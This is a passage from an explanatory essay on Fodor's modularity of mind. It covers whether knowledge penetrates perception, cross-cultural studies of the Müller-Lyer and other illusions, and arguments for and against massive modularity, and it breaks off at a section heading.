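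Fodor's wording can accommodate the illusion, because his first condition allows a module to use current stimulation, such as a beep, without specifying which sense it comes from. However, a module that takes in both flashes and beeps has a wider domain than the systems for color or shape that Fodor had in mind. The illusion therefore casts doubt on the boundaries within perception, but not on the boundary between perception and thought.

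### Missing speech sounds

Phoneme restoration comes closer to being a case of knowledge influencing perception. The psychologist Richard Warren played listeners a sentence about state governors meeting their legislatures, with a cough replacing the first "s" in "legislatures". Listeners filled in the missing sound. This result alone isn't a problem for Fodor, because only one English word fits the gap, and the language module can find it in the list of words in its own database.

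A later version of the experiment is more troublesome for encapsulation. Listeners heard either "The *eel is on the axle" or "The *eel is on the orange," where the asterisk marks the missing sound. They heard "wheel" in the first sentence and "peel" in the second. Several English words would fit the gap, so the word list alone cannot determine which one listeners hear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that context seems to matter after all. A defender could still propose that the list links words that often occur together, such as "wheel" and "axle," in which case the system would need no knowledge of how vehicles work. A better test would use sentences in which the right word depends on an unusual fact that the listener has only just learned.

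Fodor's other defense is that context affects what listeners are ready to report rather than what they hear. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two. In a typical test, people say whether a stimulus was present. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well their answers distinguish trials with the stimulus from trials without it. The criterion, *c*, measures how ready they are to say yes. Context appeared to change the criterion, and Fodor took this to show that the effect was not perceptual.

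In *Action potential influences spatial perception*, Jessica Witt (2016) explains why this inference is unsafe. She and her colleagues simulated the Müller-Lyer illusion as a true change in how long the lines look. The simulation produced a large change in *c* and none in *d′*.

Suppose people have to say whether a line is longer than a standard. Without fins, they say "longer" on 84% of the trials when it is longer and on 50% of the trials when it isn't. Outward fins make every line look longer, and the figures rise to about 98% and 84%. Converted to z-scores, the two rates go from 1 and 0 to about 2 and 1. Their difference, *d′*, stays at about 1, while *c*, which is minus their average, moves from about −0.5 to −1.5. The fins change how long the lines look, but the statistics are the same as if people had only become readier to say "longer."

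So the change in criterion does not show whether phoneme restoration is perceptual or merely a response bias. Caplan thought the choice between the two was partly artificial, because context can only lead a recognition system to settle on an expected word with less evidence from the sound. On his view, this would be a real but small influence from outside the module.

Fodor's third condition still has to be met, since a cough has replaced part of the signal. But people often cough during conversations, and listeners fill such gaps without feeling that they are solving a puzzle. Phoneme restoration is therefore a better candidate than the McGurk effect, although the evidence does not rule out a system that relies on associations between words.

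### Remembered color

Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues (2006), in *Memory modulates color appearance*, asked people to adjust the color of pictures of fruit until the fruit looked gray. People tended to go past gray, toward the opposite of the fruit's usual color. According to Scientific American, all 14 participants made the banana slightly blue, by between 4 and 13 percent. The researchers' explanation is that a truly gray banana still looked a little yellow, and people added blue to cancel the yellow. The Psychologist reports that the same people had no trouble adjusting plain spots of light to gray, so the procedure probably didn't cause the shift.

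If the explanation is right, knowing that bananas are yellow changes how they look, even in an ordinary picture. But the information may come from within the visual system. Hansen and colleagues attribute the effect to "high-level visual memory," and a visual module could store which color usually goes with a certain shape.

An older finding that Firestone and Scholl discuss suggests how to test this. When a picture can be seen in two ways, people tend to see a familiar shape, such as the profile of a woman, as the object and the rest as background. This tendency disappears when the picture is upside down, even if people know what the shape is, so it depends on familiar contours rather than on knowledge as such. An effect of remembered color would be compatible with encapsulation if it worked the same way, but much more damaging to Fodor's theory if it changed as soon as someone learned a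 new fact about an object's color.

Researchers also disagree about whether the banana looks yellow. Firestone and J. J. Valenti tested this in *Finding the "odd one out"* (2019). If a gray banana looks yellowish and a slightly bluish one looks gray, then the gray banana should look like the odd one out when both are shown beside a gray disk, even though it is physically the same color as the disk. Valenti and Firestone did not find this pattern, and they doubt that the effect changes appearance at all.

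Witzel, Olkkonen and Gegenfurtner (2016) replied in *Memory colours affect colour appearance* that none of Firestone and Scholl's objections applied to this work. They also offered a Bayesian model in which the visual system combines the incoming signal with an object's typical color. Witzel has developed a quick demonstration of the effect that works even on screens that aren't carefully calibrated. A conference abstract, *Top-down knowledge can affect perception when the input is ambiguous*, describes a search for a less controversial version. Its title restricts the claim to ambiguous input, where an account of outweighed beliefs would predict an effect.

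Remembered color is currently weak evidence against encapsulation. The effect is small and disputed, and even a clear demonstration of it would not settle whether the memory belongs to the visual system.

### Effort and distance

If an intention changed how far away something looked, the influence would clearly come from outside vision. Witt, Proffitt and Epstein (2004) reported such a result in *Perceiving distance*. People who had thrown a heavy ball gave larger estimates of the distance to a target than people who had thrown a light one, but only if they intended to throw to the target rather than walk to it. Likewise, the effort of walking raised estimates only for people who intended to walk.

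Adam Woods and colleagues repeated the heavy-ball experiment in 2009 with different instructions. They asked some people to report how far away the target looked, and others how far away they felt it was, taking nonvisual factors into account. As Firestone and Scholl explain, the ball's weight affected only the second group's answers. People who had struggled to reach the target seem to have concluded that it was farther away than it looked. The original result therefore does not meet Fodor's second condition.

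Other findings of this kind have similar explanations. In one experiment, people who wore a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper, but the difference disappeared when the researchers told them the backpack held monitoring equipment. Only participants who had guessed the purpose of the experiment had shown the effect. *Task Construal Influences Estimations of the Environment* (2021) varied effort by having people lift objects onto shelves, hop on one leg or carry a backpack, and found no effect on estimates of height or distance in the first three of its four experiments.

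Firestone and Scholl devised a more general test, named after the painter El Greco. Some people once thought he painted elongated figures because an eye defect stretched everything he saw. But the defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so a figure that matched what he saw would have had normal proportions. Similarly, if people judge an object by matching it to something else, a distortion that affects both should cancel out.

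Firestone and Scholl applied this to a report that doorways look narrower to people holding a wide rod. In the original experiment, people matched the width of an opening with a measuring tape. Firestone and Scholl replaced the tape with a second opening. If the rod made openings look narrower, it should have done so to both, and the effect should have disappeared. People still gave smaller estimates, so the effect could not have been a change in how the openings looked.

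Witt replies that disproving some effects does not disprove all of them, and that one sound example would be enough to show that the ability to act can influence perception. Her best-developed candidate comes from a game like the early video game Pong. People use a paddle to block a moving ball and then judge its speed. They judge the same ball to be faster when the paddle is small. They do so whether they rate the speed from 1 to 7, compare the ball with another moving object, or classify it as closer to a slow or a fast example.

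The effect is also absent in cases where Witt's theory predicts no effect. When the ball travels in a straight line, a small paddle blocks it about as well as a large one, and paddle size has little effect on judgments of its speed. Paddle size also has no effect when people who haven't played the game watch a computer play.

This evidence is better than that from the original study of thrown balls, but it is not conclusive. People might judge the ball to be fast because it feels hard to block, and this effect would also disappear when paddle size made no difference to the task. Even if perception does change, the influence might come from systems that control movement rather than from beliefs. Such an influence would count against encapsulation but not necessarily against cognitive impenetrability.

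Researchers also disagree about attention. Golfers who are playing well judge the hole to be larger, and Firestone and Scholl suggest that this is because things often look larger and closer when people attend to them. They treat attention as similar to moving the eyes, which changes what the visual system receives. But people can choose what they attend to. If attention also changes how the system processes its input, intentions affect perception in a way that is harder to dismiss as a change of input.

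### Predictive processing

Some researchers think that encapsulation is mistaken in principle. According to predictive processing, the brain is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below, and the lowest level predicts signals from the senses. Only errors, the differences between prediction and input, travel upward, and each level uses them to revise its predictions. *The modularity of action and perception revisited* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2018) describes how a related theory, active inference, extends this to movement. An organism can reduce error either by changing its prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true.

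In Bayesian terms, each level supplies the one below with prior probabilities, which are expectations held before the evidence arrives. If a person's beliefs are at the top, they might seem to influence every stage of perception. The philosopher Andy Clark concludes that the lines between perception and thought become "fuzzy, perhaps even vanishing." The philosopher Jakob Hohwy similarly finds no border in the hierarchy that would stop predictions from passing down.

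The anatomy of the brain seems to support the view that cognition influences perception, because many pathways run from higher areas back to lower ones. Firestone and Scholl accept that these pathways exist but doubt that they are strong evidence against encapsulation. Parts of the visual cortex are also active when people imagine or remember things, so a signal arriving there may contribute to imagination or memory instead of perception.

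The philosopher Zoe Drayson argues that although each level of the hierarchy influences the one directly below it, it does not follow that the top level influences the bottom. Suppose someone sees a distant figure on a path and learns that it is Maria, not her sister. This changes the level that identifies people, which predicts an outline for the level below. But if the sisters have the same build, the predicted outline is the same for both, so the news does not affect the processing of edges further down.

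Drayson's argument shows that such a hierarchy can be encapsulated, but not that human vision is. If Maria were much taller than her sister, learning this could change the predicted outline and perhaps the edges too. Researchers still have to find out which information travels down and how far. Hohwy thinks beliefs affect perception only when the input is noisy or uncertain, which would explain why the Müller-Lyer illusion persists in good light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers, including Drayson, go further and argue that predictive hierarchies are modular in their own way.

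Baltieri and Buckley, by contrast, describe active inference as non-modular. However, their main concern is whether the brain can work out the state of the world separately from choosing movements. Perception and action could be inseparable in this sense even if neither had access to most of what a person believes.

### Whether perception must be encapsulated

Another argument for encapsulation is based on the speed of perception. People recognize a scene in a fraction of a second, which would be impossible if the perceptual system had to check every belief first. Checking combinations of beliefs would take even longer, since ten beliefs have 1,024 possible combinations and a hundred have about 10<sup>30</sup>. Perception must be tractable, meaning that the brain can complete it with the time and energy it has. On this argument, that is possible only if perceptual systems cannot access most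 of the information in the mind.

The philosopher Richard Samuels identified a gap in arguments of this kind. A tractable system may have access to everything even though it can't examine everything. For example, a reader in a large library can find a telephone number quickly by opening one book. Tyler Brooke-Wilson (2023) goes further and argues that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for tractability. The library example illustrates why it isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, since a program that knows only the rules of chess is thoroughly encapsulated but cannot examine every possible game. Tractability depends on how a process searches and calculates, and a small database is only one way to help.

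Brooke-Wilson's argument removes a reason to think that perception must be encapsulated, but not the evidence that it is. Perception might still have evolved to use a closed database, particularly if this also protects it from mistaken beliefs.

Müller offers a different argument from necessity, based on how perception begins in infancy. A newborn receives patterns of light and must come to see objects. It can't use knowledge of the world to interpret the patterns, because it needs perception to acquire that knowledge. Müller compares this to a computer, which needs some built-in routines before it can load anything else. He concludes that infants must have an innate visual module. The comparison is reasonable, but it shows only that some visual processing must work without learned beliefs at the start. Beliefs could still influence that processing later.

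Two philosophers have proposed versions of modularity that allow thought some influence on perception. E. J. Green (2020) suggests that perception is limited to a bounded range of dimensions, such as color, size and shape, whereas thought can deal with anything. On this view, beliefs may affect perception, but only within those limits. Sam Clarke (2021) suggests that thought can change the connections between modules or the input a module receives, without adding to the module's database. For example, a mental image of a banana might enter the same temporary store as signals from the eyes. Both think their restrictions are strong enough to keep perception tractable.

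Clarke's version stays closer to Fodor's, because each module still works only from its input and its own database. Green's drops the first of Fodor's two conditions, since it allows a belief to enter into the processing, but keeps the second, since a module still could not use much of what the person knows. If remembered color really is an effect of knowledge on vision, Green could accept it, but Clarke would have to show that the knowledge affected only the input.

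These versions are harder to refute and correspondingly less informative about what perception cannot do. They also make it harder to use modularity to separate perception from thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if modules need not be encapsulated, some ordinary examples of thinking may also be modular.

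## Neutral observation and cultural differences in perception

Fodor's interest in encapsulation came partly from the philosophy of science. Scientists who disagree about a theory usually try to settle it by observation. But if scientists' theories change what they see, two opponents could look at the same experiment and see different results, and neither could use it to persuade the other. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, suggested that astronomers who followed Ptolemy and those who followed Copernicus "work in a different world." If perception is encapsulated, however, both groups see the same sky whatever they believe. Fodor called this theory-neutral observation.

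At the end of his 1985 summary, Fodor linked the New Look to other ideas he considered relativist: that culture determines people's values, that social class determines their science, and that the grammar of their language determines their metaphysics. On such views, people can criticize a belief only within a framework they share, and nobody can rationally criticize the framework itself. Fodor wrote that he hated relativism "more than I hate anything else, excepting, maybe, fiberglass powerboats." He thought it overlooked "the fixed structure of human nature," and he saw modules as part of that structure, because if a mind has modules, not everything in it can affect everything else.

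Encapsulated perception would not refute all of these ideas, because two people could see exactly the same things and still take all their values from their cultures. But it would give people with different frameworks some shared evidence to argue from.

### The exchange with Churchland

Fodor developed the argument in a 1984 paper, "Observation Reconsidered," and the philosopher Paul Churchland replied in 1988. Their exchange is a main subject of *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* (McCauley and Henrich, 2006).

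Churchland objected that even if Fodor were right that perception is encapsulated, observation would not be neutral. Fodor himself held that perceptual systems interpret their input using built-in hypotheses about the world. Churchland argued that these hypotheses prejudice observation even if everyone shares them.

Fodor answered that he had meant observation that is neutral between the theories scientists consciously hold, not observation free of all theory. For example, two physicists who disagree about the nature of light will both see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal and will agree on where a dial's needle points. They may share an error, but their dispute about light did not cause it. This answer is good enough if observation only has to settle most scientific disputes, but it is less convincing as a defense of a "theory-neutral foundation for knowledge," which, as McCauley and Henrich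 point out, Fodor also claimed.

Churchland also objected that people can retrain their perception. He argued that no one had ever expected a new belief to immediately change how things look, since learning to see differently takes time. McCauley and Henrich therefore distinguish synchronic penetration, in which a present belief or a new way of looking at something changes perception within seconds, from diachronic penetration, in which the change takes weeks or more of experience or training. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists in someone who has just measured the lines, but this is evidence only against synchronic penetration.

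Churchland gave several examples of retraining. Musical training changes how people hear music, and people can learn to switch between the two readings of an ambiguous picture. People who wear lenses that make everything look upside down are disoriented at first, but after a couple of weeks they see more or less normally.

Fodor replied that Churchland would have to show that learning music theory, and not just listening to a lot of music, changes what people hear. He attributed the switches in ambiguous pictures to changes in where people fix their eyes. He accepted the lenses as a case of diachronic penetration, but thought we should expect this exception because the brain must keep adjusting the relation between vision and movement as people's bodies grow and change shape.

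Fodor allowed that long experience might affect perception, but he knew of no reason to think that "just any old learning or experience" could do so. He considered such effects harmless as long as people with ordinary differences in experience still agreed about what they saw. McCauley and Henrich find most of his individual replies sensible but complain that he never stated in advance which exceptions his theory allows. This criticism is fair, because a theory is hard to test if it explains each exception only after someone has found it.

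The Müller-Lyer illusion was a better test, because Fodor had said that it was not a special case. Churchland speculated that people who grew up in certain environments might be immune to it but cited no evidence, although researchers had published relevant data more than twenty years earlier.

### The illusion in different societies

In the 1960s, the psychologists Marshall Segall and Donald Campbell and the anthropologist Melville Herskovits organized tests of nearly 2,000 people. McCauley and Henrich present the Müller-Lyer results for 17 groups, 11 of which were African farming societies. The others were San foragers from the Kalahari, Aboriginal Australian foragers, Hanunóo farmers in the Philippines, mine workers in South Africa, white South Africans, and residents of Evanston, Illinois.

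Ethnographers who already knew the communities did the testing, following a 70-page instruction booklet. They showed people pairs of lines and asked which was longer. The lines were red and separated by a gap from the black fins, so that people would not include the fins in their judgments. The researchers used the answers to calculate how much longer the line with ordinary arrowheads had to be before people were equally likely to choose either line.

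In the Müller-Lyer illusion, adults in Evanston saw the two lines as equal when the line with inward fins was 19% longer than the line with outward fins. The difference was only 1% for San adults and zero for Suku children in the Congo. The Evanston adults were significantly more susceptible to the illusion than every other group.

Susceptibility to the illusion also varied with age. The researchers tested adults and children aged 5 to 11 in twelve societies, and in nine of them the adults were less susceptible. Fodor had believed that children were less susceptible than adults. Other studies of Americans found that the illusion weakens between the ages of 5 and 12, grows somewhat stronger until about 20, and then stays constant until old age. The averages for children and adults from the same society were closely correlated (r = 0.81), so most of the difference between societies was already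 present by age 11.

Segall and his colleagues proposed that the illusion depends on growing up among carpentered objects, such as rectangular rooms and furniture. The psychologist Richard Gregory described how this might work. A vertical line with outward fins resembles the far corner of a room, where the wall meets the floor and ceiling, while a line with ordinary arrowheads resembles the near corner of a building. If two lines make equally long images on the retina, the visual system takes the one that seems farther away to be longer.

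McCauley and Henrich do not depend on this explanation, and they mention exposure to perspective drawings as another possible cause. They argue as follows:

1. Groups differ greatly in their susceptibility to the illusion, and some are almost immune.
2. There is no reason to attribute these differences to genes.
3. The differences therefore come from what people experience, mostly in childhood.
4. So experience shapes the part of vision that produces the illusion, and does not merely trigger an inborn plan.

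They conclude that vision is diachronically penetrable during development, and that not everyone sees the illusion Fodor cited most often. They add that most people in human history grew up in surroundings more like those of the San than Evanston, and so probably did not see the illusion.

McCauley and Henrich acknowledge that the data do not show that a present belief can change the illusion, or that long experience can change it in adults. They compare vision to language, since adult native speakers of Japanese have trouble hearing the difference between English "r" and "l." The data on the illusion support neither Churchland's view that adults can retrain their perception nor Fodor's view that people from different places see the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the data as compatible with modular vision, provided that experience can set some features of a module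 while it develops.

There is a little evidence about adults. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compared non-experts with people whose work involves examining images. When the two Müller-Lyer lines differed in length by 28 to 36%, the experts chose correctly 96% of the time and the non-experts 87%. When the difference was 20% or less, the groups did equally well. The experts' training may have weakened the illusion, but people who judge sizes well may also be more likely to choose this kind of work.

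### The case against a cultural origin

Henrich and colleagues (2010) argued that psychologists rely too heavily on people from "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies, and used the Müller-Lyer data as their leading example. They described the illusion as a kind of "culturally evolved by-product." Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this description is almost certainly wrong.

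Some of Amir and Firestone's evidence comes from animals. In one experiment, guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When shown two lines of equal length with fins attached, the guppies chose the one that looks longer to people. Pigeons, parakeets, horses and capuchin monkeys also seem to see the illusion. Animals in captivity often live among right angles too, and *Perception of optical illusions in ungulates*, a study of goats, sheep, guanacos and llamas, notes that this might have made its zoo animals more susceptible. Amir and Firestone reply that the guppies grew up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants. The fish could see the tank's corners only from the inside, yet they responded to both kinds of fins.

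People who have had little or no sight provide more direct evidence. Researchers in India tested nine children, aged 8 to 16, who had been born with dense cataracts in both eyes. Within hours of first seeing clearly, all nine judged the line with outward fins to be longer. Henrich and colleagues objected in 2022 that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude, and the children might have had some sight earlier in life. Amir and Firestone answer that nine children choosing at random would all pick the predicted line only once in 512 times. They also cite studies in which people blind from birth, some of whom could not tell light from dark, felt the illusion when they touched raised lines. Gregory had studied a man who regained his sight after fifty years of blindness and was largely unaffected by such illusions, but that is a single case. The evidence from touch makes it hard to believe that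 the illusion requires experience of seeing corners.

The illusion also doesn't require straight lines. It works when curves replace the fins and when the whole figure consists of dots. Catherine Howe and Dale Purves used a laser scanner to measure distances in natural scenes. They found that a line with outward fins in an image tends to come from a longer physical object than a line with arrowheads does. The same tendency appeared in scenes with buildings, but it was no stronger there. Henrich and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people's vision adapts to their surroundings. Amir and Firestone reply that the adaptation could have happened during evolution, and that even if each person learns it, the necessary information is available in societies without carpentry.

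Amir and Firestone also criticize the data from the 1960s. Segall and his colleagues excluded many participants whose answers seemed confused or biased, including more than half of the participants in some groups. With everyone included, the Zulu results were closer to the Western ones. One tester admitted feeling an urge to correct people who gave unexpected answers. The results also fit the carpentry hypothesis poorly, because the Bété of Ivory Coast had rectangular houses but experienced only a weak illusion, while the Zulu lived mostly in round houses and were slightly more susceptible than average.

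McCauley and Henrich defended the data partly by citing similar differences that the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found around 1900. But Amir and Firestone point out that in a later study by Rivers, the Urali and Sholaga people, who lived in the jungle in India, experienced a stronger illusion than English participants.

These arguments are strong evidence against the claim that culture creates the illusion, but weaker evidence against the claim that culture affects its strength. If nine children all choose the same line, their choices show that they see an illusion, but not whether it is as strong for them as for people in Evanston. The San result is too uncertain to establish that any group is immune, but the differences between societies could still be partly real.

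### Recent studies of other illusions

The strongest new evidence for cultural differences comes from the Himba of Namibia. The Coffer illusion is a black-and-white pattern in which people can see rectangles or circles. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of participants in the United States and Britain saw only rectangles or saw them first. Among Himba from traditional villages, 96% saw only circles or saw them first.

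This is a very large difference, but Fodor's reply about ambiguous pictures applies to it. People might notice different shapes because they look at or attend to different parts of the pattern. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* adds that more research would be needed to attribute the difference to the shapes of people's buildings.

Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, present their results as a reply to Amir and Firestone. They compared city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a town and rural villages in Namibia. They report profound differences in how these groups saw several illusions, including the café wall illusion, in which parallel lines between rows of staggered tiles look tilted. The groups also differed in amodal completion, which is seeing a partly hidden shape as continuing behind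 whatever covers it. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, which appears to describe the same research, reports that rural Namibians often did not see things that were obvious to British and American participants, and vice versa. Attention is a less obvious explanation for these effects than for the Coffer illusion. However, these results do not contradict Amir and Firestone's evidence about the Müller-Lyer illusion, since some illusions could be innate and others learned.

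Earlier work with the Himba used the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones. The illusion was weaker for Himba living traditionally than for English participants, and stronger for Himba who had visited a town even once. Amir and Firestone note that the researchers did not control who went to town, and that the number of visits made no difference. If exposure to buildings caused the change, more exposure should probably have had a greater effect.

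Other comparisons have found little cultural difference in susceptibility to illusions. Michael Frank and his colleagues found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion between people in the United States and China, although Chinese participants said more about the background when describing pictures. In *When stripes in clothes deceive*, horizontal stripes made a dress look thinner to participants from both an Eastern and a Western culture. *Do illiterates have illusions?* (2021) tested 161 people in Chennai, India, and found that literacy made no difference to how well they identified illusions. None of these studies compared city dwellers with people in remote villages, so they don't count strongly against the Namibian findings.

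### Innateness and encapsulation

The evidence from guppies and blind people supports an innate basis for the Müller-Lyer illusion, while the Namibian results suggest that upbringing affects other parts of vision. Neither bears much on encapsulation, because none of these studies tested whether a belief changed what someone saw. Cognition and Culture's *Culture and Perception, part II* explains that culture's proposed influence on the visual system is indirect, through the surroundings people build. A child's visual system could adapt to rectangular rooms without the child having any beliefs about rectangles, and in adulthood it could still be unaffected by anything the person believes.

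McCauley and Henrich think that Fodor must also rule out such effects of experience, because otherwise people in different cultures could see differently even if perception is encapsulated. This is a good argument against his claim that everyone's observations agree. But it doesn't show that the differences are cases of cognitive penetration, and Amir and Firestone doubt that they would meet the other requirements for it.

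Reading is an example of perception that is learned but may still be encapsulated. When symbols replace some of the letters in a word, people who view it from far enough away may seem to see real letters in the gaps. No one is born knowing how to read, so this effect must depend on experience. Firestone tested whether the meaning of a sentence also affects it, using one in which a woman "w##t to the doctor for a w##t on her foot." If context shaped what readers saw, they should have seen "went" and then "wart." Instead they reported seeing "west" both times, even though that made no sense.

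Cultural differences are therefore a greater problem for Fodor's appeal to a fixed human nature than for theory-neutral observation. If people raised in villages and cities see some figures differently, then perception depends partly on where a person happens to grow up, which is the kind of accident Fodor wanted to exclude. But two scientists from the same city who hold opposing theories would still see the same thing. Scientists from different places might see it differently, though not because of their theories, and they could still measure the lines in the figures.

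## Central cognition and the massive modularity hypothesis

People who measure the Müller-Lyer lines come to believe that they are equal, although the lines still look unequal. Philosophers call forming a belief in this way the fixation of belief, and Fodor assigned it to central systems. He argued that these systems are not modular, because they can use anything a person knows. Many evolutionary psychologists think the whole mind consists of modules, but they use the word in a weaker sense.

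### The argument from belief fixation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Fodor's argument in steps. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Central systems fix beliefs.
2. Fixing beliefs is an isotropic and Quinean process.
3. No encapsulated system can carry out such a process.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. Therefore central systems are not modules.

A process is isotropic if anything the person knows might be relevant to it, so nobody could list in advance every fact that might matter. For example, someone wondering whether the neighbors are away could draw on their dark windows, the dates of the school holidays, a suitcase in their hall last week, and a remark they once made about cheap flights.

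Fodor thought the same was true of science, where in principle "our botany constrains our astronomy." Carruthers mentions the pair of solar physics and the theory of evolution, which did turn out to be connected. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun was too young for natural selection to have produced the species alive today. His objection failed when physicists learned that the Sun is powered by nuclear reactions, which can keep it shining for billions of years.

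A process is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if the support for a belief depends on the person's whole system of beliefs. Suppose someone's keys are missing from their hook. They might have left them in yesterday's coat, or a burglar might have taken only the keys and locked the door again. Both explanations account for the empty hook, but the first is more believable because it is simpler and fits nearly everything else the person thinks. Astronomers reasoned similarly in the 1840s, when Uranus was straying from its predicted path. They could have changed Newton's law of gravity, but this would have undermined their explanations of the tides, the Moon and the other planets. They supposed instead that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and soon found Neptune.

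The third premise is almost true by definition. A system that cannot consult certain facts cannot treat every fact as potentially relevant, and a system with access to only a few beliefs cannot judge how simple the whole set is. An opponent therefore has to deny either that people fix beliefs in this way or that modules must be encapsulated.

### Science and ordinary thought

Fodor supports the second premise mainly by comparing higher thought with science. In his 1985 summary, he described scientific discovery as higher thought "writ large" and treated this resemblance as an assumption.

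The comparison between scientific and everyday reasoning is imperfect. Scientists can spend years on a question, and they have libraries and colleagues. A link between botany and astronomy might emerge when two people talk, even if neither knows both subjects. Someone wondering about the neighbors may have a minute and only their own memory. *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary on Fodor, disagrees profoundly with him about central processes on more personal grounds. The commentator could not find in their own beliefs the integrity that Fodor saw in his.

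Most people would probably have to admit the same. But isotropy requires only that a person can use any relevant fact, not that they always do. Someone who overlooks the school holidays will take them into account after a reminder. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny as critics of the idea that social judgment is encapsulated. Currie and Sterelny ask which facts people are "systematically blind" to when they judge one another, and point out that detective stories depend on readers' skill in connecting remote facts to a character's honesty.

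The comparison with science gives less support to the Quinean property. The person with the missing keys may choose the coat after considering a few beliefs about coats and burglars, without measuring how simple their beliefs are overall. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Fodor's conclusion doesn't require thought to be as global as science, only that it can draw on a fairly wide range of evidence, which is hard to deny.

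Barrett and Kurzban describe a case outside perception in which knowledge does seem to be blocked from influencing a response. People are reluctant to eat fudge shaped like feces, although they know it is fudge. Other researchers objected that people would eat it for a small payment. Barrett and Kurzban reply that nobody would need paying if the knowledge had removed the disgust. This is reasonable evidence that disgust is partly encapsulated. It doesn't show that belief fixation is, because these people have used the evidence correctly and believe that the object is fudge.

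### Fodor's pessimism

Fodor gloomily concluded that the more global a mental process is, "the less anybody understands it." He called this the "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science."

One of his reasons was that he thought dedicated brain circuits go with restrictions on the flow of information. If every process of thought can use all the available information, researchers should not expect to find separate brain areas for different kinds of thinking. Chandra and colleagues cite fMRI experiments that count against this prediction. One network of brain areas responded strongly to stories that required reasoning about what people think, but not to stories about physical representations, while the language network responded equally to both. Thinking about minds therefore seems to have some circuits of its own, whether or not it is encapsulated.

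His other reason was that scientists make progress by isolating a part that behaves much the same on its own as it does within the whole system. They can study how vision recovers shapes without a theory of the rest of the mind, but they cannot isolate a process that might use any belief. Fodor later added that computation itself is the obstacle. A computation responds to the structure of the representations it works on, as in the inference about John and Mary. Simplicity doesn't depend on that structure alone, because the same statement can simplify one person's beliefs and complicate another's.

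Sperber, in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, suggests how a mind made of modules could respond to context even though each module responds only to its own input. Someone who wakes and sees a wet street infers that it has rained, unless they remember that today is the first of the month, when the city washes the street. Sperber suggests that many modules are ready to work at once and compete for limited resources. The date and the wet street together make the fact about street washing more salient, so a module that uses this fact is more likely to get the resources it needs. On this account, no higher process has to search memory for exceptions.

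This works well when the person already associates the relevant facts. It is less clear what would happen if they had read last week that a film crew would be shooting a rain scene nearby, since neither the date nor the street would remind them of the article. Sperber admits that the proposal is vague and that not having been ruled out is "no great commendation."

### Modules all the way through

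Sperber's answer assumes massive modularity, which he, Cosmides, Tooby and Carruthers have defended in some form. Sperber went furthest, proposing that some modules are as small as a single concept, and even Tooby warned him against going too far.

Carruthers accepts that the thesis would be hopeless if "module" had Fodor's meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first drops speed, shallow outputs, innateness and encapsulation from the requirements, and later drops domain specificity, automatic operation and exclusive brain circuits. This leaves a system that can break down separately from others and whose inner workings the rest of the mind cannot inspect. Barrett and Kurzban's functional definition is even more permissive.

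Carruthers keeps the word "encapsulation" by distinguishing two kinds. A system with narrow-scope encapsulation, which is what Fodor meant, cannot use any information stored outside it while it works. A system with wide-scope encapsulation can use some outside information, but not all of it. For example, a system for choosing food might look up a few facts about a mushroom in general memory before producing its output. Fodor would call this system unencapsulated, but it could be encapsulated in the wide-scope sense.

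The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines wide-scope encapsulation as a lack of access to at least some outside information, whereas Chandra and colleagues describe a system that can query any small part of what the person knows, but never very much of it at once. On their description, no fact is permanently off limits, so the system could be isotropic. It could less easily be Quinean, because it never draws on the person's beliefs as a whole.

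If modules need only wide-scope encapsulation, Fodor's argument no longer shows that central systems are not modular. But then Carruthers and Fodor agree that central systems are not modules in Fodor's sense. The weaker notion also explains less, because if systems constantly draw information from one another, it is harder to see why damage to one should leave the others working normally.

### Arguments from evolution

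Carruthers's argument from design has the following steps:

1. Evolution builds complex organisms gradually.
2. It can do so only if they consist of parts that can change separately, so that an improvement to one part doesn't spoil the others.
3. The human mind is complex and evolved.
4. The mind therefore probably consists of such parts.

The philosophers James Woodward and Fiona Cowie object to the second premise. Having two lungs is a product of evolution, but the number of lungs depends on the same developmental processes that make the left and right sides of the body alike. Evolution could not easily change the number of lungs without also changing this symmetry. Development also seems to limit how far one brain area can grow independently of the rest, so selection for one mental ability may alter several.

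Cosmides and Tooby's version of the argument depends less on how evolution proceeds. Human ancestors repeatedly had to find food, choose mates and avoid danger. If specialized mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, natural selection should have produced many of them. Barrett and Kurzban compare these mechanisms to the heart and liver, which have different structures suited to their different jobs.

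Samuels replies that specialized programs might work just as well as specialized machinery. A person could have one general reasoning system and a large store of inherited instructions, some about food and others about mates. This is the same distinction as the one between Chomsky's innate knowledge and Fodor's faculties. The evolutionary argument makes it plausible that people inherit some solutions to problems their ancestors faced, but it doesn't show that each solution has its own mechanism.

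Another argument for massive modularity is that if animal minds are massively modular, and the human mind evolved from minds like theirs by small steps, then it is probably massively modular too. But the philosopher Robert Wilson points out that many small steps can together remove a feature, even if each step changes it only slightly. Most of the evidence about animals is also for domain-specific learning, which Carruthers does not require of a module.

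### The argument from tractability

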